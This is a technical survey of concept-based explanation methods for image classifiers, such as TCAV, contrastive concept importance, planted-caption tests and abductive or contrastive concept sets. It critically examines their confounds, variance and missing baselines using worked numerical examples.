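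The pictures for the dog test come from Broden, which includes the ADE20k and Pascal datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12.0% of the 10,103 Pascal pictures but in only 0.5% of the 19,733 from ADE20k. That is about 1,210 dog pictures from Pascal and 100 from ADE20k, so 92% of the dog pictures come from Pascal, while 69% of the pictures without dogs come from ADE20k. If the tester drew equal numbers of dog and non-dog pictures at random from these two datasets, a probe that labeled every Pascal picture "dog" and every ADE20k picture "not dog" would be right about (92 + 69)/2 ≈ 81% of the time without detecting dogs at all. The average accuracy of the ordinary probes happens to be the same.

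The calculation shows that a Broden probe can reach a respectable accuracy without recognising a dog. It doesn't show that the "dog" probe works this way, and the peak at the dog breeds suggests that this probe doesn't rely on the source alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training images. A class hierarchy makes this easy for "dog", because the tester can look up dogs and non-dogs in ImageNet itself. The photographs would then come from one source, although the dogs might still be on lawns more often than the other objects.

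Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks use the concepts in explanations. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room, which is implausible if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They trained linear probes to detect concepts and compared their performance with the classifier's performance on its classes. They used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right pictures first, and adjusted it for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On a bird dataset, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

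The comparison favours the classes, since the classifier was trained to recognise them, while the concepts are detected only by a linear probe on existing features. It is still a useful check for a concept such as "shower", which scored 18.8% in an explanation of "bathroom", a class that scored 43.3%. "Dog" is probably easier to detect than most concepts, because learning to separate 118 breeds from everything else should lead a network to develop features that dogs share. However, the probe may not find those features in 50 pictures.

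### How much the score changes between runs

Even with suitable pictures, training a probe gives a slightly different CAV each time, because the pictures without the concept are a random sample. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the choice of these pictures is rather arbitrary, although it can strongly affect both the CAV and the TCAV score. To measure the effect of the random sample, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept pictures fixed, varied the number N of random pictures from 10 to 300, and trained 50 CAVs for each N.

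Both their proof and their experiments show that the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many random pictures reduce it to about a tenth. The TCAV score doesn't always settle in the same way. For one layer of ResNet-50 and concepts such as "striped", they summarise the variance of the score with the curve

0.0396/N + 0.00134

The first term disappears as N grows, but the second remains. The standard deviation of the score is therefore about 0.073 with 10 random pictures, 0.046 with 50 and 0.038 with 300, and it would not fall below about 0.037 with any number of pictures.

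Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the remainder to borderline pictures, for which a step along the CAV hardly changes the logit. The score depends only on the sign of that change, which a tiny shift in the CAV can flip. If the true rate of change is exactly zero, the sign stays random however precise the CAV becomes. If it is close to zero, the sign eventually settles, but this may take more pictures to train the CAV than anyone uses. The signs also tend to flip together because they all depend on the same CAV, so scoring more pictures doesn't average the noise away.

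The dog test also used 50 pictures without the concept, so 0.046 is a rough guide to its standard deviation. By that estimate, the gap between 70% and 50% is more than four standard deviations, and chance in the choice of those pictures is unlikely to explain the whole peak. The estimate is rough because the dog test used a different layer and score, and the noise varies widely between settings. In a model that predicts income from a table of personal data, one of Wenkmann and Garreau's curves levels off at a variance of 0.0533, or a standard deviation of 0.23, so a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next would not be unusual there.

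Their remedy is to average the scores of several independent runs, which divides the variance by the number of runs. If one run has a standard deviation of 0.046, the average of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.015. Splitting a fixed supply of random pictures into many modest samples is therefore better than training one CAV on all of them. A single large sample is preferable only when the goal is a stable direction, for example to correct a bias in the network.

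Averaging removes only the errors that differ from run to run. If most of the dogs in the example pictures are on grass and most of the random pictures were taken indoors, each new CAV will partly represent grass, and averaging will make the score more stable but no closer to a score for "dog".

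## Can a hierarchy separate evidence for a breed from evidence for dogs in general?

A direction that raised the logits of all dog breeds equally would help explain why a network predicts a dog, but not why it predicts "beagle" rather than "English foxhound". In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) score concepts by their effect on the choice between two classes, then use the class hierarchy to test whether the highest-scoring concepts concern that choice or dogs in general. For these two breeds, the highest-scoring concepts mostly concern dogs in general. Across many pairs of classes, the results follow the hierarchy as expected, but directions chosen at random could produce much the same pattern.

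### Ten concepts from pictures of beagles

The user of TCAV has to supply pictures of each concept. Visser and colleagues extract their concepts automatically, following *CRAFT* (2023), which works as follows for the class "beagle":

1. Collect the images that the network classifies as "beagle", including its mistakes, and cut crops out of them.
2. Record the crops' activations in the penultimate layer as a table A, with one row per crop.
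3. Find two smaller tables, U and V, that have no negative entries and whose product UVᵀ is as close as possible to A.

Each column of V is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a crop. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). For example, it could split the activations (3, 1, 2) into 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, 0), so the crop would contain two units of the first concept and one of the second. To analyse a new image, the user keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the image's activations.

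Visser and colleagues extract ten concepts per class from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The concepts have numbers instead of names, so a person has to look at the crops with the highest coefficients to decide whether they show, say, ears or fur. *CRAFT* also warns that the decomposition is generally not unique, so the same activations can be divided into concepts in more than one way.

The concepts lose some of the information in the activations. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) compared NMF with principal component analysis and k-means clustering on ten ImageNet classes. In the last layer of a ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.57 for NMF, 0.54 for principal component analysis, which is designed to minimise this error, and 0.66 for k-means, which gives each crop only one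 concept. NMF's concepts changed much less than those of principal component analysis when extracted again from other subsets of the images. Because of the lost information, Visser and colleagues trust the order and sign of their scores more than the exact values.

### Shared evidence cancels in the margin

The quantity to explain is the margin M = z_t − z_f, where t is the target class, such as "beagle", and f is the foil, the class it is compared with. The margin is positive when the network scores the target higher than the foil.

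To divide the margin among the concepts, Visser and colleagues use Integrated Gradients. This method starts with all concept coefficients at zero, raises them gradually to their values in the image, and adds up each coefficient's effect on the margin along the way. In the penultimate layer, the logits are weighted sums of the activations, so each coefficient has the same effect at every step. The contrastive concept importance (CCI) of concept i is then simply

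CCI_i = u_i (v_i · w_t) − u_i (v_i · w_f)

Here u_i is the concept's coefficient, v_i is its direction, and w_t and w_f are the weights of the two classes. The first term is what the concept adds to the target's logit, and the second is what it adds to the foil's. (Fel and colleagues derive the same form for a single logit but print an extra factor of ½. This must be a slip, because the scores would then add up to only half of the change in the logit.)

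Suppose a concept adds 3.0 to the beagle's logit, 2.8 to the English foxhound's and 1.2 to the Rhodesian ridgeback's. The concept's CCI is 0.2 with the foxhound as the foil and 1.8 with the ridgeback. A score based only on the beagle's logit would be 3.0 in both cases.

Visser and colleagues found a similar contrast in their network, which often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several concepts raised both the beagle and foxhound logits a lot, so their effects partly cancelled when the two logits were compared. Concept 9 was important for "beagle" but mattered much less to the choice between the two breeds. Concept 2 shifted that choice towards the foxhound, although it came from pictures that the network had classified as beagles.

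The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often than with foxhounds. For the ridgeback pair, more of the same ten concepts favoured the beagle, and some hardly raised the ridgeback's logit or slightly lowered it. Visser and colleagues suggest that the network confuses beagles with foxhounds because fewer concepts separate them. That is plausible, but two pairs are too few to establish it.

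The comparison with ordinary concept importance changes both which logits are considered and how importance is measured. The ordinary scores are *CRAFT*'s Sobol indices, which measure how much a logit varies when the concepts' strengths vary at random. They are never negative, so they couldn't have shown that concept 2 counts against the beagle. The first term of the CCI formula would be a fairer comparison, because it considers only the beagle's logit but keeps the sign.

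### Deleting concepts in 202 pairs of classes

To check the scores, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 class pairs and measured how far the margin moved in the predicted direction. On average, the margin moved further than when they removed concepts chosen at random or by ordinary importance. The advantage over ordinary importance was clearest for concepts that favour the foil, as one would expect when comparing signed scores with unsigned ones.

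Much of this result follows from the mathematics. Fel and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients gives the best order for deleting concepts in the penultimate layer if the network uses the rebuilt activations. Removing concept i from the rebuilt activations changes the margin by exactly CCI_i.

Visser and colleagues took their 202-pair measurements on the original activations, which makes the test more demanding. If v has length 1, removing it turns the activations a into

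a − (a · v) v

When only one concept is removed, the margin must move in the direction predicted by the sign of the CCI, because neither a nor v has negative entries and so a · v can't be negative. Removing two overlapping concepts together can produce exceptions. The deletion test therefore mostly confirms that the calculation works as intended, and it doesn't show whether the concepts are specific to a pair of breeds.

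### How the specificity ratio works

The hierarchy test compares two effects of removing the top two concepts for a pair of classes. The fine effect, Δ_fine, is the size of the change in the margin between target and foil. The group effect, Δ_group, is the size of the change in the margin between a broader group, such as all dogs, and all other ImageNet classes.

For the second margin, Visser and colleagues combine the logits of a group G into one score:

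Z_G = log Σ exp(z_k), summed over all classes k in G

The group margin is Z_G minus the same score for the remaining classes. This equals the logarithm of the group's total probability divided by that of all other classes. Competition between breeds therefore doesn't distort it, as it could in the experiment with the "dog" direction. The two effects form the ratio

specificity = Δ_fine / (Δ_fine + Δ_group + ε)

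where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. At 0.5, the removal affects both margins equally. A value near 0 means that it mainly affects the group, and a value near 1 that it mainly affects the choice between target and foil.

An imaginary network with 23 classes shows how this works. It has three dogs, ten other animals and ten objects, and removing two concepts lowers only the dogs' logits:

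| Class | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 5 | 3 |
| English foxhound | 4 | 2.2 |
| Rhodesian ridgeback | 3 | 1.8 |
| Each of the ten other animals | 2 | 2 |
| Each of the ten objects | 1 | 1 |

The beagle's lead over the foxhound shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the fine effect is 0.2. The dogs' combined score falls from 5.41 to 3.56 and the other classes' combined score stays the same, so the group effect is 1.85. The specificity is 0.2/(0.2 + 1.85), or about 0.10. The next table shows the same calculation for other foils and for the group "animal", which has a group effect of 1.00.

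| Foil | Fine effect | Specificity, group "dog" | Specificity, group "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English foxhound | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Rhodesian ridgeback | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Tabby cat | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

### What the hierarchy test found

Visser and colleagues ran the test for 12 target classes from different parts of the ImageNet tree. For each target, they used the same ten concepts and chose foils at increasing distances in the tree. They compared each fine effect with the effects on increasingly broad groups, such as dog, carnivore, mammal and organism.

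For "beagle" against "English foxhound", specificity was low when the group was "dog" or "carnivore". It rose for broader groups and tended to rise for more distant foils. Visser and colleagues summarise these trends for all 12 targets with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of values is in the expected order and −1 if every pair is in the opposite order. The coefficients were consistently positive, which supports the direction of the trends but doesn't indicate how large the differences in specificity were.

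Visser and colleagues tested whether the selected concepts are specific to the choice between target and foil. For the beagle and the foxhound, the concepts were largely not specific. Those that mattered most to this choice had a larger effect on whether the network favoured dogs at all than on the choice itself, and Visser and colleagues say that these concepts represent much of the two breeds' "dogness".

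The concept extraction method may be partly responsible. NMF finds directions that reconstruct the activations of beagle pictures, and a large part of those activations comes from features beagles share with other dogs. Nothing in the method separates these from the features that distinguish beagles, because it never compares beagles with foxhounds. Visser and colleagues plan to try concepts shared by all classes, for example from a sparse autoencoder.

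### What the class weights predict without any concepts

The imaginary network shows both of the reported trends, even though the removal is the same for every foil. Specificity rises for broader groups because of the way the group score combines logits. When the dogs' logits fall, the ten other animals keep theirs, so the combined score of "animal" falls less. If a removal affects only dogs, adding other classes to the group always reduces the group effect and therefore raises specificity. In a real network, the removal also affects other animals, and a very high beagle logit can outweigh all the classes added to the group, so the trend isn't guaranteed. Where it does appear, it could have the same cause.

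The rise for distant foils can follow from the class weights. Let p be the part of the activations that the removal subtracts. Each logit z_k then changes by −w_k · p, so

Δ_fine = |p · (w_t − w_f)|

Δ_group ≈ |p · (w̄_G − w̄_R)|

Here w̄_G is the average of the group's class weights, with each class counted in proportion to its share of the group's probability, and w̄_R is the same average for the remaining classes. The second formula is accurate for small removals. In the imaginary network, it gives a group effect of 1.88 instead of 1.85.

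Changing the length of p scales both effects by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so specificity depends only on the direction of p and the two differences between weights. If the target and the foil have similar weights, w_t − w_f is short and the fine effect is small whatever the direction of p. Specificity is then low unless the removal also has little effect on the group.

If p points in a random direction, the median specificity is

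‖w_t − w_f‖ / (‖w_t − w_f‖ + ‖w̄_G − w̄_R‖)

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The table shows what this means if every class has weights of length 1 and the group difference also has length 1.

| Cosine similarity of target and foil weights | Length of w_t − w_f | Median specificity of a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
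| 0 | 1.41 | 0.59 |

In the first row, if the two differences are at right angles, only about 9% of random directions will have a specificity above 0.5. So if dog breeds have similar weights, almost any direction will have low specificity for "beagle" against "English foxhound" and higher specificity for "beagle" against "toaster".

Weights follow the hierarchy to some extent. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, trained eight networks on 100 ImageNet classes and linked the classes with the most similar weights. They then found the depth of each linked pair's closest common ancestor in the WordNet tree, counting the top as level 1. The average depths were mostly between 7 and 8, compared with about 8.4 to 9 when they linked the classes by their distance in WordNet. On the golden retriever's branch, level 7 is "animal", level 8 is "chordate" and level 14 is "dog".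 The result supports a broad match between the weights and the tree, but it doesn't establish that two breeds of hound have nearly identical weights.

Networks sometimes treat two classes as similar even though they are far apart in the hierarchy. One network gave similar weights to "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a reef fish, probably because they appear in the same photographs. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about birds, which WordNet places closer to cats than to planes, although a bird in the sky looks more like a plane. Such pairs could help show whether specificity depends on the weights or on the hierarchy. If specificity is low for pairs that have similar weights but are far apart in the hierarchy, the weights are the better explanation.

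The similarity between related classes also depends on training. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) compared the distances between classes in a ResNet-50's features with those in WordNet. The correlation reached 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. In neural collapse, the extreme case, every class is equally far from every other, and a random direction would no longer tend to have lower specificity for similar breeds. Neural collapse can happen only once a network classifies all its training images correctly, so it limits the argument but does not describe most ImageNet classifiers.

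### The missing baseline

Visser and colleagues do not report repeating the hierarchy test with random directions, which would be the obvious baseline. Their deletion test includes a random choice of concepts, but it draws them from the same ten and measures how far the margin moves rather than specificity.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a language model uses a grammatical property by removing the directions that encode it from the model's activations. As a baseline, it removes the same number of random directions and compares the damage. If the random removal does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

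Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated this experiment with the language model BERT. The original technique removed 779 directions to erase information about how words depend on each other, which lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 8.7%. Removing 779 random directions lowered it even further, to 4.7%. A more precise technique removed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. Only this second comparison suggests that BERT uses the information.

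Two random directions would probably have little effect on an image classifier's margins either. But specificity is a ratio, so it can follow the expected pattern even when both effects are tiny. Testers could therefore repeat the test on the same foils and groups with random directions, and also with two of the ten beagle concepts picked at random. If specificity still rose with the distance of the foil, testers would learn little from the trend about the concepts that CCI selects.

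The trend for broader groups needs a separate control. Malashin and colleagues compare WordNet superclasses with random groups of the same sizes. In the hierarchy test, the random groups would have to include the target and keep its close relatives only by chance. If specificity rose as much for these groups as for "carnivore" and "mammal", group size would be enough to explain the trend.

### A smaller margin can leave the prediction unchanged

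Even with these controls, the test wouldn't show that a concept is causally necessary, because specificity doesn't account for how far the target class is ahead of the other classes. The imaginary network still predicts "beagle" after the concept is removed.

The ratio also does not show the direction of the change. Removing a concept that favours the foxhound can produce the same specificity as removing one that favours the beagle, although the first removal strengthens the prediction "beagle". Searching for the smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction would test necessity more directly.

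A low CCI also does not show that a concept is unnecessary. In the label hierarchy, "dog" is necessary for both "beagle" and "English foxhound". If a network had a direction that added 4 to the logit of every breed, the CCI of that direction would be 0 for these two classes. Removing the direction would leave the beagle logit just as far above the foxhound logit, but a cat class whose logit had been 3 below the beagle's would now score higher than both.

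## Do tests that plant or remove a concept give a firmer answer?

Tests that plant or remove a concept give a firmer answer when the experimenter can change the concept without changing the rest of the picture. If someone prints the word "cat" on photographs of dogs, the caption and the animal indicate different classes, and the predictions show which one the network responds to. An experimenter can change captions, colours and beaks in this way, but not a superclass such as "feline".

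### Four relations in one scatter plot

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, planted captions and colours to test their own method. The method gives every image two probabilities. T is the probability that the network assigns to the class, and C is the probability that the image shows the concept. C comes from a concept classifier, which is a copy of the network's later layers retrained on example images of the concept. They plot all the images with C on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis. Each of four relations between concept and class leaves one corner of the plot empty.

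| Relation | Images that must not occur | Example for the class "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | T high, C low | every "dog" prediction has a "dog" caption |
| Sufficient | C high, T low | every "dog" caption gets the prediction "dog" |
| Negative necessary | both high | no "dog" prediction has a "cat" caption |
| Negative sufficient | both low | every image without a "cat" caption gets the prediction "dog" |

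The first two relations are the ones Feng and colleagues measure, applied to two sets of predictions instead of to predictions and labels. The other two deal with concepts that rule a class out.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili argue that if a copy of the network's own layers can't learn to detect the concept from the activations those layers receive, the concept can't have influenced the class through the original layers. A failure to detect it is therefore evidence that the network doesn't use the concept there, provided that the retraining worked. If the copy does learn to detect the concept, that shows only that the information is available, and the network may still not use it.

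To turn an empty corner into a score, they pick a threshold t and count an image as a counterexample to necessity if T > t and C < 1 − t. (One sentence in the paper describes the opposite case, but the formulas use this one.) They then compute

P = P(C > 1 − t | T > t)

R = P(T < t | C < 1 − t)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of images with the class that also show the concept, which is the class-conditioned measure on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the share of images without the concept that also lack the class. A low threshold is strict. At t = 0.2, for example, an image with a class probability of 0.3 is a counterexample unless its concept probability is at least 0.8. The final score is the area under the F1 curve as t runs from 0 to 1. The scores for the other three relations use the same formulas with T and C swapped, with 1 − C in place of C, or both.

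### What would unrelated scores give?

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili treat 0.5 as the value for no relation. The proof takes three lines. If T and C are independent, the conditions after the vertical bars make no difference. If both are also uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then

P = P(C > 1 − t) = t

R = P(T < t) = t

F1 = 2t² / 2t = t

and the area under the line F1 = t from 0 to 1 is one half.

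The second assumption rarely holds, because trained classifiers tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose T is always 0 or 1, with a share a of the images at 1, and C is likewise 1 for a share b. If the two are unrelated, P equals b and R equals 1 − a at every threshold, so the area is

2b(1 − a) / (b + 1 − a)

With two equally common classes and a concept in half of the images, the area is still 0.5. With ten equally common classes and a concept in a tenth of the images, it is 0.18 for "necessary". For "negative necessary", b becomes 0.9 and the area is 0.9, even though the concept and the class are unrelated.

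This matters for one of the planted tests. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained a network on handwritten digits, with a different pair of colours for each digit. The colours of the digit 1 scored 0.86 as necessary for the class "1" and 0.93 as negative necessary for the class "0". The first score is far above its baseline of 0.18, but the second is barely above its baseline of 0.9, so it may reflect little more than the rarity of both the class and the colours. The network's real scores were probably less extreme than 0 and 1, which would change both baselines. Shuffling the concept scores among the images and recomputing the area would give the right baseline for any network.

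### Captions that contradict the picture

The other planted concept was a word. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili printed "cat" or "dog" in white letters, at random sizes and angles, on ImageNet photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one network on photographs with the correct word and another on photographs with random words. To teach the concept classifier the caption without the animal, they scrambled the pixels of the photographs before adding the word. For the first network, the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as necessary for the class "dog". For the second, they found no relation between the caption and the class.

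A score of 0.98 doesn't by itself show that the network uses the caption. If every dog in the test images has the caption "dog", a network that uses only the animal will get the same score. The test needs images with the wrong caption. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe such a set for one of their experiments, with all four combinations of animal and caption and a wrong caption on half of the images. Two ideal networks would label these images as follows.

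| Animal | Caption | Network that responds to captions | Network that responds to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | dog | dog |
| dog | cat | cat | dog |
| cat | dog | dog | cat |
| cat | cat | cat | cat |

The first and last rows alone cannot distinguish the two networks. When all four rows are equally common, none of the images the first network labels "dog" have a "cat" caption, but half of those the second network labels "dog" do. The negative-necessary score for the caption "cat" is then 1 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili measured 0.96 for a real network, so it followed the captions almost completely.

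The wrong captions make this an intervention because the experimenters chose the word separately from the animal, so the animal can't explain why the word and the prediction go together. Random assignment of treatments serves the same purpose in a medical trial. The evidence would have been more direct if the experimenters had compared the predictions with the words they printed instead of with the output of a concept classifier, which can make mistakes. In an earlier layer, replacing that classifier with a linear one made all four scores for the "cat" caption nearly equal, whereas the original had given 0.78 for "negative necessary" and 0.89 for "negative sufficient".

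On the same mixed images, they calculated the directional derivative, the quantity behind the TCAV score. A small step towards the caption "cat" raised the output for "dog" on every image. The TCAV score would therefore be 1, the highest possible, even though the caption "cat" in practice prevents the prediction "dog". A small step towards a caption can have the opposite effect to a full swap. The directional derivative can therefore be misleading, but this test covered only one layer of one network, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

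Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe all of their scores as causal, but they use "A causes B" to mean the logical implication A ⇒ B, which holds if no image has A without B. On natural photographs, this describes which things occur together. They also applied the method to a scene-recognition network, using 10,000 unaltered photographs. It ranked "grass" as the most necessary concept for "soccer field", but they did not test whether removing the grass changed the prediction.

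The same is true of nested labels. If the network and the concept classifier are both accurate, the corner for "Persian cat without feline" will be empty no matter what the network responds to. The experimenter can't add mismatched pictures here, because every Persian cat is a feline.

### Which concepts can a prediction do without?

For a network that is already trained, the alternative to planting a concept is to remove one. Taking out one concept at a time can miss concepts that stand in for each other, so Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts. They define two kinds:

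- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, whichever of the other concepts they erase. No smaller set inside it is enough.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction while all other concepts stay. No smaller set inside it does this.

Suppose a network predicts "ship", and the lead of "ship" over the next class is −2 when every concept is erased. "Harbour" adds 3 to the lead, and "mast" and "water" add 1.5 each. With all three present, the lead is 4. Erasing any one of them leaves it positive, so testing concepts one at a time would show none to be necessary. But "harbour" alone is enough for the prediction, and so are "mast" and "water" together. These are the two abductive explanations. The two contrastive explanations are "harbour" with "mast" and "harbour" with "water", since erasing either pair lowers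 the lead to −0.5.

Each contrastive set in the example contains at least one concept from every abductive set. It has to, because otherwise some abductive set would survive the erasure and keep the prediction. One of the three search algorithms uses this fact to find both kinds together:

1. Choose a smallest set of concepts that overlaps every contrastive set found so far and doesn't contain any known abductive set. At the start, this is the empty set.
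2. Erase everything outside the chosen set and run the network.
3. If the prediction stays, drop concepts from the chosen set one by one as long as it still holds. What remains is an abductive set.
4. If the prediction changes, the erased concepts contain a contrastive set. Restore them one by one as long as the prediction remains changed.
5. Repeat until no new choice is possible.

In the ship example, the first round erases everything, which changes the prediction. Trimming then leaves one of the two contrastive pairs. Three more rounds find the other three sets. Of the other two algorithms, one tries all sets of up to two concepts, and the other tests sets found for one image on the other images.

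The erasure takes place in the network's second-to-last layer. Canizales and colleagues use a linear map to translate an image's activations into CLIP's. Since CLIP also embeds texts, they can obtain a direction for "harbour" from captions such as "a photo of a harbour", without labelled pictures. They change the activations so that "harbour" scores zero, translate the result back, and run the last layer on it to get a new prediction. They compare three ways of making the change. Their own method makes the smallest change that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and keeps all other scores as they were.

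A concept's score can also be negative, meaning the image points away from that concept. For some ships, one contrastive explanation was a positive "bay" score and a negative "countryside" score. Setting the "countryside" score to zero makes the image more like countryside, so "erasing" a concept can mean adding something the image lacked.

### A few explanations for hundreds of images

Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP and versions of the classifiers ResNet18 and VGG19 on two datasets, RIVAL10 and EuroSAT. RIVAL10 has ten ImageNet-based classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT has satellite pictures of ten kinds of land. The vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts. The researchers searched for explanations of what they call behaviours, such as all the pictures of cars that a network classifies correctly, or all the pictures of lakes that it mistakes for pasture.

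One combination of algorithms found an average of more than 10,000 abductive sets per image for the lakes, but many images share the same sets. For each of the four behaviours in the main comparison, at least one way of erasing concepts gave five or fewer sets that together covered every image tested. Sets of one or two concepts tended to cover more images than larger sets. However, Canizales and colleagues included only images whose prediction changed when they erased the whole vocabulary.

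They then asked Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, which concepts were relevant to each behaviour. Most explanations consisted largely of relevant concepts, but many also included irrelevant ones. Two of the five most common explanations for CLIP's correct classifications of farmland were single concepts, "fairy" and "coal". Canizales and colleagues treat such cases as signs that a network relies on irrelevant concepts. It seems at least as likely that the direction obtained from the word "fairy" overlaps with something that satellite pictures of fields contain. Erasing the direction shows that it matters to the prediction, but its name still comes from a caption.

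Calling a set of concepts "sufficient" also relies on an assumption. Proving that ten concepts out of 300 are enough would require checking about 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues instead run a single check, with all the others erased, and assume that restoring a concept never makes a successful check fail. They tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts one after another. The prediction held in 99% of the checks for lakes mistaken for pasture, but in only 53% for rivers that ResNet18 mistook for farmland. Many of the supposedly sufficient sets for those rivers therefore stop being sufficient once other concepts are restored.

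Contrastive sets depend less on the assumption. Canizales and colleagues prove that a single check per set identifies them correctly, as long as the search also checks every smaller set. The faster algorithm drops one concept from the set at a time, so it can miss a smaller set. For example, if erasing three concepts changes the prediction, erasing any two of them doesn't, and erasing the first alone does, the algorithm stops at three and reports a set that changes the prediction but isn't the smallest.

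### Does an erased concept really disappear?

An intervention on activations works only if it removes the intended concept and little else. Canizales and colleagues checked this with separately trained linear detectors. On pictures with wheels, the wheel detector averaged 0.92 before any change and 0.79 after they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and translated the activations back. Erasing "ears" instead lowered the average to 0.84. So erasing "wheels" left most of the wheel signal in place, and much of the drop also occurred when they erased an unrelated concept.

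For VGG19, translation alone did more damage than erasure. When Canizales and colleagues translated the activations to CLIP and back, the score of a "horns" detector fell from 0.99 to 0.44. Erasing "horns" as well lowered it only a little further, to 0.28. They count these checks as passed because the erased concept became weaker each time. They acknowledge that VGG19 did worse, probably because its 4,096 activations pass through a space with only 512 dimensions.

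They also note that erasure pushes the activations slightly outside the range that real images produce. A test of sufficiency can erase nearly the whole vocabulary at once, so it must change the activations much more. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing concepts or activations unlike any the last layer received in training. Removing the same number of random directions, as in amnesic probing, would help distinguish these explanations.

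### Known answers from edited and artificial images

Editing the picture avoids the doubt about what a direction stands for. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) ran a network on two copies of each image, one with the concept and one without, and took the difference between the outputs as the true effect. The images were slides of lymph node tissue, and the network had learned from slides on which the cancerous tissue had extra contrast. The edit changed the contrast by 3%, which is almost invisible.

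Pfau and colleagues then checked whether explanation methods ranked the slides correctly from most to least sensitive to contrast. TCAV's directional derivative reached a Kendall's τ of −0.09, no better than chance. Their own method, which takes a larger step along the CAV and measures the actual change in the output, reached 0.85. Both figures come from a layer where TCAV did especially badly, ordering only 45% of pairs correctly. In three other layers, TCAV ordered 68 to 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 83 to 91% for the larger step. TCAV was also not designed to rank single images.

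Artificial images give the experimenter control over the training data as well. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generate pictures of shapes with chosen colours and textures. In one version of their dataset, every red shape is a triangle, just as every Persian cat is a feline. They trained a network to detect striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant, but "red" still got a high TCAV score because its CAV resembled the one for "triangle".

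Nicolson and colleagues call the score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. This shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a triangle, since it also recognised triangles of other colours. But it might still treat red as additional evidence of a triangle, which would cause no errors as long as every red shape is a triangle. Testing the network on a red striped square would settle the question, and the generator can draw one if the experimenter drops the dataset's rule that only triangles are red.

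*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, deals with the problem of unfamiliar edits. They render 50 invented species of bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and can leave out any part. Birds with missing parts also appear in the training images, so a bird without a beak is familiar to the network. They compared the importance that explanation methods assign to each part with the drop in the logit when that part is missing. Agreement between the two was a weak point for all 24 combinations of method and network. The methods were better at finding the parts that mattered than at ranking them.

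These designs give firmer answers about less realistic cases. A printed word or a change of contrast is simpler than most of the differences between a beagle and a foxhound, and the networks in all these experiments had learned from images prepared for the test. There is little reason to trust an explanation method on photographs if it fails these tests, and even a method that passes may still fail on a concept such as "fur", which nobody can add or remove at will.

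### A cat that isn't a feline

More realistic editing wouldn't let us remove a superclass such as "feline" from an image, because it describes the whole animal rather than a part like a beak. Even Hesse and colleagues, who use invented birds, always keep the body because the other parts have to be attached to something. Removing visible features such as the fur or muzzle doesn't measure the effect of "feline" either, since dogs have these too.

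Erasing a direction from the activations seems to offer a way out, because the arithmetic allows combinations that no photograph could show. Suppose the directions for "feline" and "Persian cat" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an image's activations, also of length 1, score 0.6 on both. Subtracting the "feline" component moves the activations by 0.6, but it also lowers the score for "Persian cat" to 0.12. The method of Canizales and colleagues would keep that score at 0.6, and the smallest change that does so has length

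0.6 / √(1 − 0.8²) = 1

The change is then as large as the activations. At a similarity of 0.9, it would be about 1.4 times as large. The closer the superclass is to the subclass, the further the activations have to move, and they end up representing an animal that is as much a Persian cat as before but not a feline at all. The last layer will still return a prediction, but that prediction is weak evidence of how the network handles real cats. Canizales and colleagues avoid the worst cases by removing vocabulary concepts that are too similar to class names, with 0.9 as the limit. This may exclude superclasses that a hierarchy test needs.

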